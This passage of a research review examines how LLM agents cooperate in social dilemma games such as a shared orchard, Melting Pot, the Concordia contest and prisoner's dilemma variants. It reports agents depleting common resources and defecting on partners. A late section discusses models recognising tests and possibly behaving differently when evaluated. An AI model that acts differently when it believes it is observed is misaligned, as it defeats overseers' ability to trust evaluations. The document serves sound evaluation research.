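These earlier agents used GPT-3.5 for most of their reasoning and GPT-4 only to choose actions, so the agents in the 2025 study may have understood more. But the later agents came from the same line of research and still tended to exhaust the orchard. Their low scores are good evidence that GPT-4 in this program managed the trees poorly, but much weaker evidence that it was unwilling to cooperate.

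### The longer series

After the short episodes, Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues ran a series of 1,000-step episodes with slower regrowth. They included only people, because agent groups had already exhausted the orchard within 250 steps.

With communication, people's resilience was above 0.79 in all nine scenarios. Without it, their resilience was also high, with one noticeable drop. Apples fell to about 25% of the maximum, or roughly 16, and trees levelled off at around 60%, or three or four of the six. On average, people lost two or three trees but kept enough apples on the rest for them to keep growing.

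The series slowed regrowth and lengthened the episode at the same time, and these changes may have opposite effects. Slower regrowth makes any overharvest more dangerous. A longer episode gives each tree more time to produce apples, so players have a stronger reason to protect it. People could cope with both changes together, but the results don't show how much harder slow regrowth made the game or whether the longer episode helped.

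Practice may also have affected people's scores, because they played the scenarios from mild to severe and had the most experience when they faced the worst shocks. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suggest that people's scores rose in the harsher scenarios because they adapted. This is plausible, but then the scores can't show how people would handle severe shocks without practice. The agents in the short series may not have had the same advantage, unless the program carried their memories from one scenario to the next.

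The drop without communication came in the scenario with three shocks and a removal probability of 0.3. If the sequence followed the numbering of the 2024 paper, this was the seventh scenario, immediately after the one with two shocks at 0.7. By the calculation in the first table, the three shocks removed 66% of the apples, compared with 91% for the two shocks at 0.7. Neither severity nor a lack of practice explains the drop well. A single bad episode might explain it, which is another reason the number of groups matters.

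In the longer series, equality and satiation were slightly lower when people could talk. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suggest that people may have worked together to keep the bot away from the apples. If that is why these two indicators in the score fell, they must count the bot as a member of the group.

Suppose four people and a bot eat 20 apples each, so equality is 1. If the people then limit the bot to 5 apples and eat 23.75 each, the total is the same but equality falls to 0.85. The people would get a lower score for defending the orchard against the player that threatens it. Calculating equality and satiation for the people alone would solve this problem.

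#### Does the gap hold at both lengths?

In their summary, Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues write that people are more resilient than agents "across short and long horizon experiments". However, only the short experiment allows a direct comparison, because the longer series has a human score but no agent score.

The missing data weaken the claim less than they might seem to. An orchard that is empty before step 250 stays empty, and slower regrowth would most likely have hurt agents that ate too fast even more. So these agents would probably have scored far below people in the longer series too.

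It is unknown how they would have played if they had known from the start that the episode would last 1,000 steps. It is also unclear whether every agent group collapsed, because the study describes the collapse as systematic in one place and as a tendency in another. If even one group in ten had kept its trees alive, it would have been the most interesting group to run for longer.

### An old model and a broader claim

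Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one combination of model and program, but argue that the limitations they saw may apply to other LLM agents that rely on planning, reflection and memory. The weakness could come from this design, in which case agents built this way would still have it with a newer model.

That may be true of some of the difficulties, such as those caused by a program that passes on only the nearest objects. But the study tested only one model in one program, so it can't separate the effects of the model from those of the program. Testing a different model in the same program, and GPT-4 in a different program, would show how much depends on each. The broader claim is a hypothesis until someone runs these tests.

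Nobody seems to have repeated the study with a newer model. In April 2026, Chacon-Chamorro's website still listed the study as a preprint, with no rerun among her publications. Her next paper is about learning reward functions that make agents more resilient.

The closest recent work uses a different simulation, CoMSES's *MASTOC-LLM*, built for studying how LLM agents manage a commons. Preliminary runs with Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and a version of DeepSeek R1 produced four recurring patterns of collapse, including one in which defection spread through the group and another in which agents overshot the resource and then panicked. The onset of collapse depended on how much the agents remembered and whether they could communicate. Newer models can evidently still ruin a commons, but these runs don't show whether they would do so in the orchard or how people would compare.

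### A redesign

A better version of the experiment would keep the orchard, the bot and the shocks, which are the study's strengths. The last apple makes it easy to see exactly when a player harms the group, and the shocks test recovery, which ten rounds of a matrix game without shocks cannot do. The changes in the table address the main objections.

| Problem | Change | What the change would show |
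|---|---|---|
| **Agents may misread the map** | Have people and agents play alone first, then mark last apples in half of the group episodes | Whether trees die through confusion or through competition |
| **Length and regrowth changed together** | Test 250 and 1,000 steps, each with normal and slow regrowth | The separate effect of each |
| **No agents in the longer series** | Run agents in all four of these versions | How large the gap is at each length |
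| **Difficulty rises with practice** | Randomise the order, and give agents a record of earlier episodes | How people and agents handle severe shocks with equal experience |
| **The score mixes management and recovery** | Record undisturbed play for people and agents, and report both kinds of baseline | How much each group lost because of the disruptions |
| **No mixed groups** | Replace one person in a human group with an agent | Whether an agent makes a worse partner than another person |

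The solo episodes should come first because they are cheap and could change the rest of the plan. If an agent playing alone kills trees, including trees whose last apple is marked, the experimenter should find out whether it understands the warning before paying people to play with it.

In the group episodes, the mark has to appear both on the people's screen and in the agents' text. Some people should also play from the agents' text. If they start killing trees too, the problem is the description of the orchard; otherwise, it is how the agents use that description.

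Everyone should get the same information about the episode's length. Keeping the fixed lengths of 250 and 1,000 steps is closer to the original study than ending episodes at random, which would turn those lengths into averages. The report should then give the step at which each tree died.

Ten independent groups per version would be enough to confirm a gap as large as the original study suggests, but not to rank two good models. If nine of ten agent groups lost all their trees and only one of ten human groups did, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 0.1% of the time.

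With four people to a group, the four versions need 160 people. Ten mixed groups in one version add 30. To keep sessions short, each group could play two episodes in random order, one undisturbed and one with the bot and two shocks. This gives up the full grid of nine scenarios, but the grid is less important than knowing how often groups fail in any one scenario.

Agents are cheaper to add than people. If GPT-4 is still available, the experiment should first run it in the original program to check that the new setup reproduces the old result. It should then test several current models with more than one prompt. If GPT-4 fails again and a current model in the same program keeps its trees alive, the 2025 gap was largely due to GPT-4 itself. If both succeed only when the last apples are marked, the program's description of the orchard is the first thing to fix.

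## Carrying a result over to other games, partners and models

A current model that keeps its trees alive in the redesigned orchard may not cooperate in other settings. For example, a company that wants its agents to share a computing budget with other firms' agents will have different partners and rules, and probably a newer version of the model by the time the system is running. Any of these changes could prevent cooperation, and so could the move from a game to work with real consequences. Evidence about the effect of one change is little help in predicting the effects of the others, or whether cooperation would last in a longer episode of the same game.

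### Partners the agent has not met

Agents that practise together can adapt to each other's habits and then fail with anyone else. Melting Pot, the suite that includes the orchard game, is designed to detect this. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced it with about 85 test scenarios. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 250 scenarios in over 50 games.

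The agents can practise a game as much as their developers like, but only with one another. The experimenter then tests them in the same game with players they have never met. In visitor mode, the unfamiliar players are the majority, so the agents have to fit in with existing habits. Resident mode makes the tested agents the majority and tests whether they keep cooperating when a few newcomers join.

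In one of the games, sixteen players grow berries. The more berries there are of one colour, the faster they ripen, so everyone gains if the group settles on a single colour. A player earns 2 points for a berry of its favourite colour and 1 point for any other. In one visitor scenario, four agents that prefer red join twelve players who habitually plant green. The newcomers are outnumbered and have to accept green, even though red berries are worth twice as much to them.

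Agapiou and colleagues tested agents trained through reinforcement learning, not language models. With unfamiliar players, these agents did about as badly as a randomly moving agent in three games: collaborative cooking, a version of rock-paper-scissors and a capture-the-flag game. In most other games they beat the random agent but could still improve a lot. In one cooking scenario, the random agent did best. It stayed out of the way of its skilled partners, while the trained agents interfered with them.

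Melting Pot's main score is the tested agents' average payoff, usually rescaled so that a random agent gets 0 and an agent trained specifically for that scenario gets 1. This rescaling can give bad agents high scores. In the game Coins, the random agent does so poorly that every trained agent scores high, although none learned to cooperate.

The main score also leaves out what the unfamiliar players earn, so an agent that exploits a generous partner scores well. Agapiou and colleagues suggest measuring the partners' payoffs as a secondary score when agents are meant for practical use. This secondary score is as important as the main one for any claim that an agent is a good partner.

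#### The Concordia contest

The Concordia contest, held in 2024 at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, applied the same approach to LLM agents. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The games take place entirely in text. Each agent writes what it wants to do, and a program called the Game Master determines what happens.

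The five settings were friends choosing a pub, merchants haggling over fruit, villages negotiating an alliance against raiders, contestants playing small dilemmas on a reality show, and workers deciding whether to strike. The strike is much like a public goods game. If enough workers join, everyone gets higher wages, but each worker can earn more for the day by staying at work.

The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted a final agent. The organisers gave everyone the same small language model, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and the teams wrote only the program around it. Teams had two months to practise on public scenarios, but the final test used 14 new ones, which changed the time, the place, the number of players and the partners.

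On a scale from 0 for the lowest possible score in each scenario to 1 for the highest, the agents averaged 0.426. In one scenario the average approached 0.9. Only five agents did significantly better than a baseline called the rational agent. Agents had the most trouble in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behavior. Each of these requirements lowered the average agent's expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

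No people played the scenarios, so it is hard to judge how bad 0.426 is. The small model also sometimes failed to produce a relevant reply, so part of the shortfall is incompetence rather than a failure to cooperate. The clearest sign of poor transfer is that several entrants reported markedly higher scores in practice than in the final test. The new scenarios may have been harder, but the same drop would be expected if teams had tuned their agents to the practice scenarios.

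The contest also showed how much a ranking can depend on partners. The organisers first ranked all agents with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, and then had the top five entries and the baseline play with one another. The leader of the first phase now had the lowest rating of the six, and the agent that had been fourth won.

Some of this reversal may be chance. The two agents had been only 24 points apart, so on the standard Elo scale the leader would win about 53% of comparisons. In the second phase, the winner was 128 points ahead of the former leader, which corresponds to 68%. Three other ranking methods put the former leader fourth instead of last, but none put it first.

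### Other games and other rules

Tewolde and colleagues tested the same six models under several sets of rules. When each game was played only once, the five newer models defected almost every time in all four dilemmas. GPT-4o, released in 2024, cooperated about half the time, except in the public goods game, where it free-rode about 80% of the time.

The prompts told every model to maximise its own points, and defecting is the correct way to do that in a prisoner's dilemma or public goods game played once. The results show that an operator who asks for the highest earnings should not expect restraint unless the rules reward it, but they do not show what the models would do under a different instruction.

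Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules by adding one of four mechanisms:

- **Repetition:** The same players meet again.
- **Reputation:** Partners change every round, but each agent sees its new partner's recent record. A second version also shows the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediation:** Players can hand their decision to a mediator, whose rule everyone knows in advance.
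- **Contracts:** Players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

The last two can make cooperation safe even when the game is played only once. In Tewolde and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose the players sign a contract that transfers 2 points from a lone defector to the cooperator. The defector then ends up with 1 point and the cooperator with 2, so a player earns 2 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the partner does.

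A mediator can get the same result without payments. It cooperates for both players if both delegate to it, but defects for a player who delegates alone. If the partner delegates, delegating earns 2 points and defecting earns 1. If the partner doesn't, delegating earns the same as defecting, so a player risks nothing by delegating.

The agents themselves had to propose the contracts and mediators and vote on them. The table shows the share of the possible gain that the models achieved, where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulated population that starts with equal shares of the six models. Models that earn more gradually become more common in it.

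| Rules | All six models equally common | After selection for earnings |
|---|---|---|
| **Single play** | 7% | 2% |
| **Reputation, including partners' partners** | 23% | not calculated |
| **Reputation, partner's record only** | 32% | not calculated |
| **Repetition** | 59% | 99% |
| **Mediation** | 70% | 100% |
| **Contracts** | 80% | 100% |

In theory, all of these mechanisms can sustain full cooperation among selfish players, so the differences must come from how the models handle them. Each combination of models, game and rules had only three runs, and the figures for repetition and reputation are uncertain by 10 to 14 percentage points. The large gap between reputation and contracts is therefore much more reliable than the small one between the two versions of reputation.

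Selecting models by their earnings makes outcomes worse in single plays, because it removes the cooperators. When the mechanisms are in place, it mainly removes models that use them badly, such as GPT-4o. This is encouraging for designers of agent marketplaces, but the simulation covers only six models and assumes that they don't change.

Reputation worked badly because agents cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record yet. The closest human experiment that Tewolde and colleagues found suggests that people give more when help is repaid indirectly, though it used a different form of indirect exchange. A comparison between people and agents in a game with fixed partners may therefore not hold when partners change.

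#### Why "cooperative" needs the rules attached

GPT-5.2 defected almost every time in these single plays, yet it cooperated steadily with people in Anwar and Georgalos's repeated games with chat. It therefore makes little sense to call GPT-5.2 cooperative or uncooperative in general. The evidence supports the narrower claim that it cooperates with people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with chat before every round.

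The ranking of the models also depends on the rules. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned the most under repetition and contracts but the least under both versions of reputation. This ranking is by earnings rather than cooperation rates, and a model can earn little because it is too generous. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached only 56% under contracts, and Tewolde and colleagues note that it could be too nice to models that occasionally defected.

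Results seem to carry over best between games with similar incentives. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested four families of models, each with and without reasoning. Every version played 100 single rounds each of the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game and the dictator game, in which a player decides how much of a sum to give to someone who has no say.

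The eight versions rank similarly by their results in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, with a rank correlation of 0.88. The rank correlation between the prisoner's dilemma and the dictator game is only 0.29, which is too low to distinguish from chance with eight versions. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, gave away 49% of its money in the dictator game but cooperated in just 3% of its prisoner's dilemmas.

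Another game can also pose a different difficulty. In the stag hunt, cooperating is each player's best choice as long as the other cooperates too, so even a selfish player has reason to cooperate if it expects the other to. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 still regularly failed to coordinate on the better outcome. A high score in the prisoner's dilemma does not rule out this kind of failure.

### Other models, and other programs around them

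In 2025, two teams reported that models trained to reason before answering cooperate less than models that answer directly. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and chose between a group whose members could reward and punish each other and a group without this option.

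Each group multiplied its members' contributions by 1.6 and shared the result equally. A reward cost the giver 1 token and gave the recipient 1, while a punishment cost 1 token and took 3 from the recipient. The prompts explained the rules but set no goal, so the results are better evidence about the models' default behavior than Tewolde and colleagues' single plays.

| Model | Reasons first | Average contribution | Contributions of 5 tokens or fewer |
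|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | No | 18.7 | 0% |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | No | 14.9 | 0% |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | No | 14.3 | 0% |
| **GPT-4o** | No | 13.7 | 0% |
| **o3-mini, high effort** | Yes | 12.6 | 30% |
| **o3-mini, medium effort** | Yes | 11.1 | 0% |
| **o3-mini, low effort** | Yes | 9.3 | 7% |
| **o1-preview** | Yes | 9.2 | 51% |
| **o1-mini** | Yes | 5.4 | 69% |

People contributed an average of 18.3 tokens in the experiment this design copies, far more than in Fehr and Gächter's games without sanctions, so the rules strongly affect people's contributions too. People also used punishments more often than rewards, while every model did the opposite.

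Every reasoning model contributed less than every non-reasoning model, but only o1-mini and o1-preview free-rode in most of their choices. At low and medium effort, o3-mini mostly kept giving about 10 tokens whatever happened. Its contributions rose with its reasoning effort, the opposite of what one would expect if reasoning simply made models selfish. This trend is weak evidence because o3-mini had only one run at high effort. o1-preview also had only one run.

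High contributions did not always help the group. The high-effort o3-mini agents earned 37 tokens each per round, less than the 40 they would have earned if everyone had free-ridden. Punishments probably explain this, since each one destroys 4 tokens.

Li and Shirado compared versions within the same family. The table shows how often each version cooperated in 100 single plays.

| Without reasoning / with reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
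|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o / o1** | 95% / 16% | 96% / 20% |
| **Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking** | 96% / 3% | 100% / 2% |
| **DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1** | 3% / 0% | 23% / 0% |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking** | 100% / 96% | 99% / 93% |

The OpenAI and Google models fit the claim very well, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet barely changed with reasoning, and DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated even without it. Yet DeepSeek-V3 contributed more than 70% of its tokens in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' game. Repeated play and the option to reward or punish others may explain the higher contributions, but the prompts also differed.

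A reasoning model can differ from its sibling in more than reasoning, because its developer has trained it differently. Li and Shirado therefore also had GPT-4o work through a series of steps before choosing in the public goods game. With 15 steps, its cooperation fell from 96% to 33%. This test isolates the effect of reasoning better, but GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and they could add a selfish goal as well as more reasoning. In one example, the last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest.

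GPT-4o's high cooperation with copies of itself did not carry over to partners that exploited it. In Li and Shirado's groups of two GPT-4o and two o1 agents, cooperation started at 57.5% and fell below 50% over ten rounds, because GPT-4o's cooperation fell by more than o1's rose. The o1 agents earned more than the GPT-4o agents in these mixed groups, but all-o1 groups averaged 740 points, compared with 3,932 for all-GPT-4o groups.

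#### What later results add

In 2026, Tewolde and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash defected in single plays both with and without reasoning. Qwen3-30B, which is not a reasoning model, also defected. These results make the effect of reasoning look less simple. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models on written reasoning, including those that answer directly. The instruction to maximise points could also explain the defection, because it takes little reasoning to work out that defecting scores more points.

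The prompt seems to strongly affect how often GPT-4o cooperates. It cooperated in 96% of Li and Shirado's public goods games but only about 20% of Tewolde and colleagues', although a contributor gets back half of each token in both. Tewolde and colleagues had GPT-4o reason first and told it to maximise its points. Their groups also had three players instead of four, and the two teams may have used different versions of GPT-4o.

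Other results are mixed. In one setting of *The Memory Curse*, writing out its reasoning made Llama 3.3 70B almost stop cooperating, but the reminder that Jung and colleagues added to their prompts made several small reasoning models reciprocate more. Under Tewolde and colleagues' mechanisms, models most often justified their choices by citing their own earnings and what other selfish players would do.

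The most likely explanation is that reasoning makes models better at pursuing whatever goal they infer from the prompt, so they defect when defecting earns more and cooperate when they can see that cooperating does. This doesn't explain why o3-mini tends to give 10 tokens, but it suggests that changing the rules may help more than switching off reasoning.

Models also differ too much for any one of them to represent LLMs in general. According to Teo, Affonso compared 25 models and found that the highest cooperation rate was 48 times the lowest.

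Even with the same model, a result may not hold when a different agent program runs it. All entries in the Concordia contest used the same model, but the best agent's rating in the first phase was 176 points above the worst agent's, enough to come out ahead in about 73% of comparisons between the two. A team that changes the memory, the planning steps or the prompt should test the agent again, as it would after a model update.

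### From games to practice

People's choices in these games give some indication of how they behave elsewhere. Li and Shirado cite earlier research in which people who cooperated in one game tended to cooperate in others, and their choices correlated with helpful or harmful conduct in real life. They do not say how strong that correlation was. If it were 0.3, for example, choices in the games would account for only 9% of the variation in people's real-life conduct, which is useful for studying groups but not for deciding whether to trust one person.

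There is less reason to expect this link in models. A person who is generous in both a laboratory and an office may have a generous temperament, but a model's choices can change with the wording of a prompt. Models also play less consistently from one game to another. DeepSeek-V3, for example, was generous in the dictator game but always defected in the prisoner's dilemma.

Yadav and colleagues' simulated company is closer to office work than a matrix game is, and some of the same models were tested in both. DeepSeek-R1 defected in all 200 of Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games, but it answered every request for information in the ten-round version of the company. These results are compatible because the company's prompts asked agents to cooperate, and agents lost nothing by sharing. Still, a prediction of DeepSeek-R1's behavior in the company based on the games would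 have been badly wrong.

A fair test would give the same models a game and a realistic task with the same conflict and the same stated goal. In the task, for example, agents could schedule jobs on shared computers, where every extra hour one agent takes delays the others. The experimenter could then check whether the models rank in the same order in both. The test needs more than three models, because two unrelated rankings of three would be identical one time in six. With five models, that falls to one time in 120.

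Changing the rules in both the game and the task would be even more informative. If contracts increase cooperation in the game, they should also increase it in the task. A model might be more restrained in the task than in the game but respond to contracts in the same way. The game would then be useful for choosing rules, even if it couldn't predict how much the model would cooperate.

#### When the agent recognises a test

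An agent that knows it is being tested may behave differently from one that thinks its actions have consequences. This is a real risk for these games, because *The PIMMUR Principles* found that the recent models it tested usually recognised what such simulations were for. That finding does not establish how much recognising the purpose changes the way models play.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues retested Llama 3.3 70B and o1-mini with different game parameters and with a prompt that told a story, and the models' patterns of cooperation and defection stayed largely the same. This is somewhat reassuring, but either model could have recognised the game inside the story, so the result shows that the patterns hold under new wording without showing that they would hold outside a test.

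To measure how recognizing a test affects an agent's cooperation, an experimenter has to change what the agent believes. One way is to adapt a comparison from Jung and colleagues' framework, in which some agents in one-round games read that their choice will be recorded and shown to future partners, and others read that it is anonymous. The experimenter could describe the same task as a test to some agents and give others no such hint. If the first group cooperates more, ordinary test results probably overstate how much agents cooperate in actual use.

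The agents without the hint may still guess that they are in a test. Placing the dilemma in the middle of a long, ordinary task can reduce this problem. The experimenter can then mix records of the tests with records of real work and ask the same model to pick out the tests. If the model does no better than chance, recognizing the test is unlikely to explain how the agents behaved.

### Evidence for wider claims

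| Wider claim | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|
| **The agent cooperates with unfamiliar partners** | Episodes with partners that nobody used during development, with the agent in the minority and in the majority, and payoffs for both sides |
| **The agent cooperates in other games** | Several games with different incentives, each with and without repetition, reputation and contracts, and with the same stated goal |
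| **Reasoning makes a model less cooperative** | One model with reasoning switched on and off, with the same prompts, both with and without an instruction to maximise points |
| **A new version or program behaves like the old one** | The original prompts, partners and endings, run again with the new version or program |
| **LLMs cooperate more or less than people** | Many models from several developers, and people who play the same games |
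| **Play in the game predicts conduct in use** | The same models in the game and in a realistic task with the same conflict, plus a check on whether they recognise the task as a test |

Few teams have the resources for all of this testing, and most don't need it. If a company's agents will only ever trade with one supplier's agents under a fixed contract, the company can test that pairing under that contract and repeat the test after every update, without finding out whether the model is cooperative in general. But a developer that advertises a model as a good partner for anyone needs evidence for nearly every row.
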